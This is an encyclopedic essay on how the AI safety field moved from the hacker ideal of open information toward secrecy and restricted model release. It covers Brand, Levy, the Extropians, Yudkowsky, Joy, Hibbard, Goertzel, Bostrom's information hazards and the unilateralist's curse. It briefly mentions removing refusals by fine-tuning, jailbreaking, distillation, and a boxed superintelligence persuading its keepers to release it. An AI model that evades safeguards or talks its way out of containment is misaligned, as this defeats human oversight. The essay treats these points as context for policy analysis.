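# From "information wants to be free" to secrecy and restricted model release in AI safety

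## What did "information wants to be free" mean, and what can an AI developer share or withhold?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including global catastrophe. Several people who founded the field around 2000 came from hacker and transhumanist communities, which prized open information. Hackers, in the older sense of the word, are programmers devoted to their craft, and transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. Over the next twenty-five years, many people in AI safety came to favour withholding some research, keeping AI models on their developers' servers, and limiting who may use the strongest ones. Critics, including some in the field, argue that secrecy makes AI more dangerous or mainly serves the companies that practise it.

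The dispute depends partly on what the older ideal of openness demanded and partly on what an AI developer can share, since a downloadable model lets strangers do very different things than a published paper does.

### Brand's remark and its missing half

Stewart Brand, founder of the counterculture's *Whole Earth Catalog*, gave the ideal its best-known slogan in November 1984 at the first Hackers Conference, a weekend gathering of more than a hundred programmers near San Francisco. That morning, they were discussing how to make a living from software. Bob Wallace explained that he gave away a word processor, PC-WRITE, and invited users to pay $75 for support. About 1,700 had done so, and his tiny firm would gross about $225,000 that year. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, then complained about companies that decline to sell a product and also refuse to let its engineer take it elsewhere,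 which he called "a hiding of information".

Brand answered that information "wants to be expensive, because it's so valuable." A fact that reaches someone who needs it, he said, can change that person's life. But he said information also "wants to be free, because the cost of getting it out" keeps falling, and that these two tendencies fight against each other. Wozniak replied that information should be free but your time should not. *How the Information Economy Is Being Created and Shaped* (Brand, 1985) printed the transcript.

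Both halves of the remark describe economic pressures, not moral rules. Cheap copying pushes the price of information down, while its value to people who need it pushes the price up. Brand kept repeating the two halves together, and he traced the later versions in the Long Now Foundation's *The history of "information wants to be free"*. His 1987 book *The Media Lab* set the halves side by side and predicted that each new round of devices would make the tension worse. In talks over the next two years, including one to a computer security conference, he warned listeners against clinging to the "expensive" half.

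Other people often dropped the second half of Brand's remark. Clarke (1999) collected uses of the phrase in *Information Wants to be Free*, including a 1994 essay in which the internet activist John Perry Barlow took it to recognise "the natural desire of secrets to be told". In April 1997 the journalist Jon Katz wrote in *Wired* that the free half alone was the "single dominant ethic" of the digital community. Steven Levy (2014), the journalist who moderated the 1984 session, found in *"Hackers" and "Information Wants to Be Free"* that people most often quote only the first part, some in admiration and others to dismiss it as impractical, though a fair number remember the rest. Brand told Levy that the remark was a riff on a line in Levy's book, "Information should be free". Dropping the second half therefore brought the slogan closer to the moral rule that Brand had adapted.

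### The hacker ethic

That rule comes from Levy's 1984 book *Hackers, Heroes of the Computer Revolution*, which opens with the students who gathered around a computer called the TX-0 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the late 1950s. Levy drew six precepts from their behaviour:

- Access to computers, and to anything that might teach you how the world works, should be unlimited and total.
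- All information should be free.
- Mistrust authority and promote decentralization.
- Judge hackers by their hacking, and not by degrees, age, race or position.
- You can create art and beauty on a computer.
- Computers can change your life for the better.

Nobody at MIT wrote these down at the time. As Levy tells it, the students agreed on them silently.

The second precept had a practical basis, since people cannot repair or improve a thing without knowing how it works. The TX-0 came with almost no software, so the students wrote their own tools and kept them in a drawer by the console, where anyone could take the best version and improve it. One shared puzzle was to write a routine that converted the machine's binary numbers to decimal. Early attempts took up to a hundred instructions. By combining the best of one another's programs, the students got it down to about fifty, and then a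 student named Jenson found a new method that took forty-six and posted it on a bulletin board. The third precept followed from the second, because the hackers thought bureaucracies used arbitrary rules to keep people away from machines and code.

Sharing came easily at MIT in part because there was little to sell. Levy made this point at the 1984 conference with the example of *Spacewar*, a computer game that Steve Russell wrote in 1961. Russell left the code in the drawer, and others improved it. Only about fifty computers that could run the game ever existed, so he had no market to give up.

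By 1984 the hackers had markets, and they disagreed about what they owed each other. Richard Greenblatt of MIT held that programmers must make source code, the human-readable text of a program, available to others. Robert Woodhead gave away the tools he built but would not let anyone alter his finished games because, he said, "that's my soul in that product". Bill Atkinson, who wrote graphics software for Apple, had found methods he would have loved to publish, but withheld them so that IBM could not copy them. Mark Miller objected to the premise and defended intellectual property as a good idea. In *How Digital Technology Found Utopian Ideology*, a historical study of the conference, Turner concluded that the group reached no consensus on business practice. Most of those present thought the free spread of information was a worthy ideal, though for some it was only an ideal.

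Even strong advocates of sharing set limits. Richard Stallman, the MIT programmer who founded the free software movement, argued that "generally useful" information should be free. Clarke cites his explanation that he meant the freedom to copy and adapt information, whatever its price, and that he excluded such things as credit card numbers and confidential facts about individuals. Eric Raymond, a champion of open-source software, rejected the slogan as a general truth in *The "Information Wants to be Free" Myth*. Some information, such as a technical standard, gains value as more people have it, but Raymond denied that all information is like that.

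The hacker tradition already had reasons for withholding things: income, pride of authorship, loyalty to a firm, and other people's privacy. AI safety later emphasized a different reason, the information hazard, which is the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

### The Extropians and the open society

The transhumanist influence came through the Extropians, a mostly libertarian group of the 1990s that expected technology to extend human life and intelligence without limit. The group's Extropy Institute ran an email list whose notable members, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, included Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nick Bostrom, who later directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Both organisations did much to create AI safety as a field. Other members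 included the economist Robin Hanson, the computer scientist Wei Dai and Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks.

Max More, the institute's president, wrote down the principles its members shared in *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998). The fifth of the seven, "Open Society", defends the free exchange of ideas, the freedom to criticise and the liberty to experiment, and states that "More dangerous than bad ideas is the coercive suppression of bad ideas." More argued that no group of experts can understand and control something as complex as an economy or a society. Progress therefore needs many sources of information and many simultaneous experiments, and central command cuts these off. An earlier version that More posted to the list (More, 1996) has no "Open Society" principle, but it makes much the same case against "self-proclaimed experts" under the heading "Spontaneous Order",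 with free-market prices as the model of how scattered knowledge gets used.

The principle opposes coercion but does not forbid secrecy. More allowed that people in an open society may join clubs, private communities or companies with stricter rules, so long as they consent and can leave. A laboratory can therefore withhold its own results without breaking any Extropian principle, but a government that forbids publication plainly breaks one. More also favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", though he added that Extropians would not stifle progress. He presented the document as a set of attitudes that members held to various degrees, so a name on the mailing list is weak evidence of what that person believed about openness.

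### What an AI developer can release

A hacker who shared a program in 1961 shared nearly everything there was to share. A modern AI model is made in several stages, and at each one the developer has something to publish or withhold. Researchers work out a method, and engineers write code to carry it out. The code then runs on a very large body of text, images or other data, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The developer usually trains the model further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and then runs it on its own servers for customers.

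**Ideas and papers.** A reader who learns a method from a paper can use it only with the necessary skill, data and computing power. For the largest models, almost only other well-funded laboratories have all three, so a paper mostly helps competitors and academic researchers. Papers also differ in what they help people do. Capabilities research makes AI systems more able rather than safer, while alignment research tries to make them pursue what their developers or users intend. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model when it produces an output, can contribute to both. Nobody can take back a published idea. As Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1813, in a passage that Clarke reprints, once someone divulges an idea, "the receiver cannot dispossess himself of it". Withholding an idea delays its spread but may not prevent it, because other researchers may find it independently.

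Someone who has the training code can reuse or change it, and can see exactly how the developer built the model, including details that papers leave out. They still need the data and the computers to train a comparable model. The developer can use a licence to forbid certain uses, but that restrains only people who fear a lawsuit. Deleting the original does not remove the copies other people have made.

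**Training data** lets outsiders train their own models and check what an existing model learned from, including whether the data contains private records, copyrighted books or instructions for making weapons. Here too, the developer can stop distributing the files but cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

**Weights** are the most disputed kind of release in the AI safety debate, because the recipient gets a working model without paying to train it. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer having any record of its use. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples to change its behaviour. Fine-tuning costs a small fraction of the original training, and it works as well for removing a refusal as for teaching a model medical vocabulary. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of policy on open-weight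 AI in several jurisdictions, states that developers cannot recall weights after release and that users can get round the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning or by jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model answers what it would normally refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment, similarly found that misuse is harder to prevent and to trace when the weights are open, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026).

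Weights are also an extreme case of Brand's paradox. A leading model costs a fortune to train and almost nothing to copy.

When a developer offers a model through a hosted service, customers send requests over the internet and receive answers, but they don't receive the model's weights. The developer can keep logs, filter requests, ban users, fix weaknesses or switch the model off, so this is the one form of release that it can largely undo. It cannot take back answers already given, or fully prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on the hosted model's outputs so that it picks up much of the same ability. The developer's control also creates problems for honest users, such as researchers, who need the company's permission to study the model and may find that the company has changed or withdrawn it without warning.

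A developer can share some of these and withhold others. It may publish its methods but not its weights, or release the weights and say little about its data. In a staged release, a developer publishes a model in steps, usually smaller versions first, while watching for misuse. In a restricted release, it gives the model only to selected users, or gives the public a version with some abilities blocked. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers like these, with the degree of openness based on a risk assessment, and reports that developers and governments have no shared standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly.

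### Open source and open weights

Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and pass on the program. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whether or not its data and training code are public. People often call any downloadable model "open source", which blurs this difference. A closed model's weights stay with its developer, and outsiders can use the model only through the developer's service, if at all.

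Model weights reveal less than source code does. A programmer can read source code and see why a program does what it does, but nobody can learn this just by reading a file of billions of numbers, and interpretability researchers can so far account for only part of what such numbers do. At the 1984 conference Stallman complained that without the source "you can't change the program around and learn something". Open weights help far more with changing a model than with learning from it. Anyone who has the weights can change the model freely, but they need the data and the code to rebuild it from scratch or check what went into it. This matters for the claim that openness makes AI safer by allowing outside inspection, because inspectors with only the weights can test and probe a model and still not know how it came to be that way.

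How much it matters that a release is permanent depends on how one expects AI to develop. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. In a hard takeoff, AI would go from roughly that level to vastly superhuman within days to months. If progress is gradual, society can recover from a harmful release by patching software, passing laws and building defences. A hard takeoff would leave no time for that, and a great deal would depend on who held the code or the weights just before it began. Yudkowsky expected something like a hard takeoff in 2000, yet he planned that year to build the decisive AI as an open-source project.

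## When did the early singularity movement turn against open development?

Yudkowsky's plan for open-source AI lasted little more than a year. In *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, posted to the Extropians' email list on 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that open-source AI could start a new industry and, if work began soon, lead by 2010 to the Singularity, meaning the creation of an intelligence greater than any human's. By April 2001 he no longer planned to develop the AI itself as open source, but he gave engineering reasons for the change, not danger. The argument that some knowledge is too dangerous to share developed separately, and in 2012 people in the movement still disagreed about whether it applied to AI.

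### An open plan with a quiet ending

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed building a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person and redesigns itself, each improvement making it better at the next. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology, by which he meant machines that build things molecule by molecule, was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, probably through war. He wanted a superhuman AI in place first to prevent that. He guessed that, at the pace of the time, nanotechnology would arrive around 2010 and AI around 2020, and he proposed open development to speed up AI and close the gap.

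The centre of the system would be Aicore, a reasoning framework that would be open source, like Linux. Other developers would write modules that taught it about particular subjects, such as a company's cash flow. Yudkowsky wanted its first job to be dull: finding bugs and cutting the cost of software. Businesses would adopt it to save money, and their programmers would contribute improvements to the project. Flare, a new programming language that was easier to build and explain than an AI, would come first and attract volunteers. Once the industry existed, a final project, Elisson, would use its work to create the seed AI.

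Yudkowsky argued that an investor would probably insist on a proprietary design, which would leave the project with ten paid developers instead of one paid developer and a thousand volunteers. He also sketched a "patentleft" licence, under which any company that built on Aicore would have to let open-source projects use its patented inventions. In his plan, all code on the direct path to the Singularity had to be open, but side products, such as software for teaching children, could stay closed if a private company would spread them faster.

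Yudkowsky also saw openness as a defence against his own organisation. He feared that the board of a future Singularity Institute would lose its nerve at the last moment, or meddle with the design and demand "unworkable Asimov Laws", rules of obedience like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. If the code was open, the engineers could fork the project, taking a copy and carrying on without the board. He wrote that secrecy "usually serves nobody but the people holding the secret", and he wanted the institute to publish its accounts and salaries too, so that a breakaway group could set up a rival more easily.

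The last step, however, was to be private. When Elisson looked ready, the institute would "quietly" rent the best available supercomputer and run Elisson on it. Yudkowsky had dropped an earlier idea of running the AI on many people's computers across the internet, largely because it might provoke public protest or regulation. If governments intervened, he was prepared to move the project abroad or, in the extreme case, continue it anonymously. He would let anyone read and copy the code, but he did not want the public or its representatives to decide whether to switch the AI on.

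### Closing the AI and opening the tools

In July 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He then added a note to the top of the plan, on a page last modified on 25 April 2001. He wrote that much of the document was obsolete and that the institute "does not currently plan to develop via an open-source method". A private research team would instead design the seed AI in three stages. He said he now understood seed AI better and thought it might take fewer resources than he had assumed, so an entire AI industry might be unnecessary. The open-source plan would remain a fallback if the problem proved harder than expected.

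On 12 July 2001 a member of the Extropians' list asked why the institute did not start a project on SourceForge, a website where volunteers collaborated on open-source software. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: question for the singularity institute people*, replied that it might open the development of tools, but that the AI itself did not seem suited to the method. He gave three reasons:

- Open source works best when people already understand the thing they are building. Linux, for example, was not the first version of Unix.
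- Volunteers want to see running code that does something interesting, and a general AI might need a great deal of work before it could do anything at all.
- Open source suits a loose, scattered team, while an AI would need a very close-knit one, especially at the beginning.

He said he had learned this from reading Eric Raymond, the open-source advocate. But the original plan had already cited Raymond at length as an argument for openness, and had acknowledged much of the difficulty. It warned that Aicore consisted of new ideas rather than improvements to existing tools, that getting an AI application running would take a long time, and that Elisson might need a centralised effort. His position changed when he came to think a small team would be enough, because those difficulties then outweighed the benefit of extra labour.

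Four days later, Yudkowsky (2001), in *PROJ: Flare*, invited programmers to register their interest in Flare, which the institute would run as an open-source project. The project had no funding and had not formally begun, though one programmer in Atlanta was interested in leading it as a part-time volunteer. The institute was therefore planning in practice to keep its tools open and its AI closed. None of Yudkowsky's three reasons involved a terrorist, a careless rival or a design too dangerous to publish, and MIRI later based its 2018 policy of secrecy on different grounds from his.

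### Joy, More and the limits of knowledge

The case against sharing dangerous knowledge came from Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had given away software that grew into the university's widely used version of Unix. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), published in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, warned of "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Joy argued that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would soon need only knowledge. Individuals or small groups could then do enormous harm, and the harm would be worse because the products could copy themselves.

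Joy rejected moving into space because it would abandon most of humanity, and defensive shields because they might be as dangerous as what they were meant to stop. He concluded that people should relinquish the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He argued that if open access to knowledge now threatened extinction, it was common sense to reconsider it, however long people had valued it.

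Joy proposed that nobody should have certain kinds of knowledge, rather than that a trusted few should keep it secret. His proposal would have required more openness in one respect, because inspectors would have to check laboratories and companies. He pointed to the United States' decision to give up biological weapons and to the treaties that followed. He admitted that the new technologies would be harder to police than nuclear weapons because they had large commercial uses, and that inspection would reduce people's privacy.

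Max More, who had put the defence of open societies into the Extropian Principles, replied to Joy within weeks in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He placed Joy in a tradition of book burning and state control of science, and called relinquishment both unworkable and unethical. He argued that six billion people would never agree to it, and that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons even though these are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. If only responsible people held back, the least responsible would end up with the most powerful tools. He also argued that relinquishment would deny sick people treatments that the same research could produce.

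Max More did accept "fine-grained" voluntary limits, such as nanomachines designed to stop working without some uncommon ingredient. But evidence could not settle part of his disagreement with Joy. Even if relinquishment improved humanity's chances of survival, he wrote, it might be the wrong choice for people who valued the search for knowledge and the effort to overcome human limits.

Yudkowsky also rejected Joy's reasoning. In *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, a post from spring 2001, he complained that Joy treated a 60% risk to humanity's existence and a 20% risk as the same total disaster. Someone who could not tolerate any such risk might refuse the smaller one and end up with the larger, and Yudkowsky held that slowing down would increase the danger. He was moving the AI project away from open development at the time, but he still wanted to build the AI quickly.

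Joy found an ally in Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts of intelligent machines had first alarmed him. In 2000 Kurzweil had thought broad relinquishment impractical, an objection More borrowed from him, but in 2005 he and Joy both objected to the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome. Scientists had reconstructed the virus, which killed about 50 million people, and the US government had published its full genome in GenBank, a public database. The journal *Science* had required this as a condition of printing the research. Kurzweil and Joy (2005) called the publication "extremely foolish" in *A recipe for destruction*, published in *The New York Times*. They argued that a bomb-maker with a design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, whereas someone with the genome could try to add the virus's eight genes to an ordinary flu strain. They estimated that an atomic bomb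 in a city could kill up to a million people, and a released virus tens of millions or more.

Defenders of publication said the data would help scientists detect and resist future pandemics. Kurzweil and Joy thought most of that benefit was possible without publishing the full genome. Scientists could publish specific findings, such as a mutation that might help explain why the virus was so deadly, and perhaps share the full sequence with colleagues who gave security assurances. They also called for international agreements on such publications and a large biological defence programme. Their comparison with the bomb shows that a virus needs no rare ingredient, but not how many people have the laboratory skill to make one. They conceded that building the virus from scratch would be difficult and that it was too late to withdraw the genome.

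### OpenCog and a short-lived return to open source

The Singularity Institute had not permanently committed to closed development. In 2008, it and Novamente, AI researcher Ben Goertzel's company, provided the first funding for OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI from code that Novamente had released. According to OpenCog's *The Open Cognition Project*, the institute began paying for a full-time engineer, Gustavo Gama, and a part-time AI developer, Joel Pitt, in January. That summer, Google supported eleven students who wrote free software for the project. OpenCog's stated aim, which included tools for safety, was to speed up the arrival of beneficial AGI.

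Goertzel took the title of the institute's Director of Research, though by his own account he directed only OpenCog there. The relationship faded after Michael Vassar succeeded Tyler Emerson as the institute's leader. Goertzel (2010) recalled in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* that the institute decided OpenCog no longer fell within its focus, and he later gave up the title. The timing suggests that the project had depended heavily on who led the institute.

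### Hibbard's case for an open design

Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made the most direct argument for openness in the year the institute funded OpenCog. His first concern in *Open Source AI* was corruption. Modern societies rely on experts and officials to act on other people's behalf, and these agents are tempted to serve themselves. He argued that the designers of a superhuman AI would be acting for all of humanity, whether or not they or the law recognised it, and that the temptation would be intense. People can check their agents only if they can see what the agents are doing, so Hibbard wanted the design to be public, which would let everyone else oversee the builders. Yudkowsky had wanted open code in 2000 for a different reason, to protect the builders from their overseers.

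Hibbard's second argument was that openness would help catch mistakes. Yudkowsky hoped to prove mathematically that an AI would keep its friendly intentions as it changed itself, but Hibbard doubted that anyone could do this. He argued that because an AI has to carry out its intentions in the physical world, a proof about those intentions would also require a proof about what the AI could achieve there, which the AI researcher Shane Legg had argued was impossible. Without a guarantee, Hibbard thought the next best safeguard was to have as many intelligent people as possible look for flaws. Even if a proof existed, other mathematicians would need to check it, and programmers would need to confirm that the design met its conditions.

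Hibbard also thought that safe AI would require laws, and that the public would accept them more readily if experts they trusted could read the design. He was puzzled that the institute wanted strict constraints on AI while its best-known thinker had expressed contempt for politics, since he could not see who except governments would enforce the constraints. He asked whether the institute meant to build an AI that would take control of the world before governments could react. He acknowledged, however, that it was now sponsoring an open-source project under Goertzel.

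He recognised that malicious or incompetent people might use an open design, but argued that benign and competent people should build AI first and that their AIs should then stop the harmful ones. This only works if the better-intentioned side has time to win, so he also had to address the fear of a hard takeoff. He predicted that progress would be gradual up to human level, and that the public would meet household robots and talking software long before then. A further leap beyond human level might take years or decades, because a mind has to learn by interacting with the world. He expected democratic governments, with more resources than anyone else, to use that time to win the race.

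Hibbard conceded that humanity had arguably benefited from keeping the details of nuclear and biological weapons secret, but he thought they were a poor comparison for AI. Weapons only destroy, he argued, so the elites who control them lose wealth and legitimacy by using them. An elite that used AI selfishly would become richer and more powerful, and could use it to stop anyone else from building their own. He therefore thought secrecy would protect the people he most feared.

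Hibbard's practical evidence was more limited. Since 1989 he had released several open-source systems for displaying scientific data in three dimensions, and he found their users generous and helpful. He called this evidence anecdotal. It is also of little use for judging the risk of misuse, since few people would have had a motive to use such software to harm others.

### Goertzel's reply to the institute

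By 2010 some of the institute's supporters were telling Goertzel that they hoped OpenCog would fail, because otherwise it might kill everyone. Goertzel named the belief behind these comments the "Scary Idea": that anyone who builds advanced AGI without something like a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race. He said he had found no clear written argument for it, so he assembled one from conversations and online material. It had four premises:

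1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to care about humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon drift into having no respect for them.
3. A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AI reaches a certain level, and people could do little to stop it.
4. Unless the AI has a provably friendly design, a hard takeoff would probably produce a system that does not respect humans' right to exist.

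Goertzel found the first premise reasonably plausible. He rejected the second because human values have changed many times and survived. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely before an AGI had clearly shown the general intelligence of a very bright person, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. He had no firm view on the fourth premise. He also did not expect anyone to prove a practical AGI safe, since nobody could state human values precisely enough and an efficient general intelligence would probably be somewhat unpredictable. The premises are Goertzel's reconstruction of a position he opposed, so they are better evidence of what he was arguing against than of what each person at the institute believed.

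Goertzel also wrote that anyone who accepted the Scary Idea should not build practical AGI or publish papers on the theory of how to build it. This applied the argument from danger, which is absent from Yudkowsky's three reasons of 2001, directly to AI research. Goertzel instead proposed to proceed "carefully and openly". Researchers would build simple systems such as artificial toddlers and robot helpers, study their behaviour and develop a theory of AGI ethics from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to go on or pause. Goertzel worried more about "nasty humans" using early AGI for destruction than about a hard takeoff.

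Two years later he took up that worry with Joel Pitt, a developer whose work on OpenCog the institute had once funded. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) reported that the institute now preferred closed approaches. They favoured open development but called this preference an intuition, and acknowledged that terrorists might fork an open project and make something terribly destructive. They countered that a closed group gets less criticism of its code and risks having its work seized by outsiders or taken by a defecting member. They also distrusted any self-appointed elite that claimed to know what was best for everyone.

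They also reversed the usual argument for delay. They reasoned that the same ideas would produce faster progress on the better computers of ten years later, so people should develop AGI early, while progress was slow enough for ethical theory to keep up. That argument depends on early work not speeding up the later stages, which is hard to guarantee when the early work is public and anyone can build on it.

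### The premises behind the dispute

Both sides considered the speed of takeoff important, but it did not by itself settle whether development should be open. Yudkowsky's open plan had assumed a fast takeoff, but in 2000 he feared interference with the AI more than the AI itself. For someone who also believes that most designs would be lethal, a fast takeoff is a reason to withhold a design, because a single careless group could make a fatal mistake. But a fast takeoff also makes a closed project more dangerous if its leaders are corrupt or mistaken, because nobody would have time to correct them. One of Goertzel and Pitt's safeguards was a community of AGIs that would restrain any member that went wrong, but they admitted that it would fail if that member underwent a hard takeoff.

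The sides also disagreed about government. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, called the institute's neglect of politics a fundamental error and quoted its prediction that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". Yudkowsky challenged him to name one specific, enforceable rule that would improve the odds. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered that unregulated AI was very likely to be unsafe, but did not claim to know exactly how to regulate it. Supporters of open development were themselves divided on government's role. Hibbard relied on democratic governments to win the race, while Goertzel and Pitt thought a ban on AGI research would be almost impossible to enforce and might push the work into less responsible countries.

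The main disagreement about misuse was over Joy's view that knowledge alone would soon be enough to do great harm. Goertzel and Pitt replied that much dangerous knowledge was already public and that terrorists made little use of it, apparently because people who join such groups can seldom turn cutting-edge research into working systems. They added that nobody knew how much protection this gave, even against the technologies of 2012.

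## What is an information hazard, and who should decide to withhold one?

Joy, Kurzweil and Goertzel had each argued about particular technologies. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who had once been on the Extropians' list, wanted a general vocabulary for the harm that true information can do. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) called the risk of such harm an information hazard. He left out lies and errors, whose dangers he thought obvious. His 2009 draft had already covered the same material.

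### Bostrom's types of hazard

Bostrom sorted hazards partly by how the information travels. Three of his types bear directly on AI research:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon or the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The 1918 flu genome that Kurzweil and Joy wanted to withhold is an example.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. The thought of using nuclear fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Merely showing that something is possible can also encourage others to attempt it.
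- An attention hazard comes from pointing to something that is already public. An attacker has countless methods to choose from, and experts who discuss which ones worry them most make the search shorter.

In AI, a file of weights would be data, a training method would be an idea, and a company's announcement that its model can do something dangerous could draw attention to that capability. Withholding the weights doesn't keep the method secret or stop the announcement from drawing attention.

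Bostrom described three more ways information can do harm. A template hazard is the risk that people or firms will copy a bad example. In a signalling hazard, what someone communicates reveals something about the sender. Able academics, for instance, may avoid an important topic that attracts crackpots because they don't want to look like crackpots themselves. An evocation hazard comes from how something is told, such as when a vivid description sets off a reaction that dry prose would not.

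Bostrom also sorted hazards by their effects. In an enemy hazard, an opponent learns something and becomes stronger. For example, spies and leaks may soon pass a country's new weapon designs to its rivals. Bostrom reasoned that if a country can keep only about one generation of weapons secret, inventing faster may not lengthen its lead and may just bring both sides to more destructive weapons sooner. An intellectual property hazard is the risk that a rival firm will obtain a company's ideas, which gives the company a reason for secrecy unrelated to public safety.

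Two of the types concern AI most closely. An artificial intelligence hazard comes from a program's own abilities. For example, a superintelligent system that could only exchange text with its keepers might still persuade them to release it. A development hazard arises when progress in a field gives people new abilities that cause harm, regardless of whom they are competing with. Bostrom's example was the basic physics that made the atomic bomb possible. The case for withholding AI research rests mainly on development hazards, because superintelligence might result from many papers together, though not from any single one.

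### Why Bostrom did not call for general secrecy

Bostrom listed the harms information can cause, but did not try to measure how common they are or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge. He wrote that in many cases "the best response is no response", because society may invest too little in information even after accounting for its dangers, and ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge. When partial information causes the harm, publishing more may help. People who want to limit a hazard can also choose not to look for the information, which requires no censorship.

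He was also wary of the people who would keep the secrets. He noted that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and he quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's argument that many insiders owe their power mainly to their access to classified material. Kantrowitz thought that openness in peacetime would make a country stronger, even in purely military terms.

Bostrom ended with two opposing responses and did not choose between them. Universities could give up their unquestioning commitment to the pursuit of truth and consider which fields to promote, leave alone or impede. Outsiders would have to take part in those decisions because scholars tend to favour their own fields. Alternatively, society could hold to free inquiry on the grounds that it has brought great benefits and that attempts to control it are dangerous. Bostrom observed that the best reason for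 the second policy might itself be an information hazard, the risk that the norm of telling the truth may decay if people allow convenient exceptions to it.

Suppression can also backfire, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. Bostrom cited *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

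### The basilisk that a ban made famous

Yudkowsky had made this mistake in 2010 on LessWrong, the community blog he had founded. In July a user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence designed to serve humanity might still punish people who knew about threats to human survival but had not given all their spare money to reducing them. Fear of punishment would make people donate, which would improve the chance of a good outcome. The AI would be especially likely to target people who had thought about this argument, so merely reading it might put someone at risk. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills with a glance. Roko offered it as a reason not to build such an AI.

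Other users generally rejected the argument, objecting that once the AI existed it would gain nothing by punishing people for the past. Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and its discussion, and banned the topic for several years. According to the Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, a few months later an anonymous editor added the story to an online article about LessWrong and inferred from Yudkowsky's comments that the site's users accepted the argument. The website RationalWiki eventually gave the basilisk its own article, which remained the main source for years because LessWrong's users could not discuss it on their own site. By 2014 the basilisk had reached the webcomic *xkcd* and the magazine *Slate*, which called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time".

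Yudkowsky later wrote that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko. He said he had never thought the argument was correct and saw no benefit to anyone in reading it, but feared that some unknown variant might work. Bostrom's definition covers only true information, so an unsound argument was at most a possible hazard. Yudkowsky's reasoning still made some sense, since deleting a worthless idea does little harm if the deletion works. But the public rebuke and lasting ban drew far more attention than the post would have. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* (Bensinger, 2015) called the response a bad strategy either way. If someone might have repaired the argument, Yudkowsky should not have scolded Roko in public, and if nobody could, the continuing ban was a poor way to teach people about real hazards.

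Deletions also provoked users who cared about openness. In the protest post *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, waitingforgodel promised a website that would show posts as moderators deleted them.

One episode can't show how often suppression fails. A commenter on Bensinger's post pointed out that nobody hears about censorship that works, and the Alignment Forum account warns against drawing strong conclusions from such an unusual case.

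### The unilateralist's curse

Yudkowsky controlled the site where Roko posted but not what other sites published. Dangerous information often has several holders, any of whom can release it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that such a group tends to publish too much even if every member cares only about the common good. They imagined scientists who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference.

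Suppose that ten laboratories hold the same result, which would do more harm than good if published, and that each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe and publishing it. The chance that all ten withhold it is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. With twenty laboratories, it is about 88%. In general, if each of N laboratories has a probability p of making this mistake, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

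Bostrom and colleagues derived p, each holder's chance of wrongly publishing, from a simple model. Each holder estimates the value of publishing, with a random error, and publishes if the estimate is above zero. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each holder has about a 16% chance of publishing. With four holders, the chance that at least one publishes is about 50%. The problem resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the object's value. The most optimistic holder decides the outcome, so adding holders doesn't improve the decision the way it tends to when a group averages its judgments.

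The 65% figure depends on the laboratories making their mistakes independently. If all ten relied on the same analysis, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of publication would fall back to 10%. Real researchers read the same papers and talk to one another, so the true figure would usually lie between the two.

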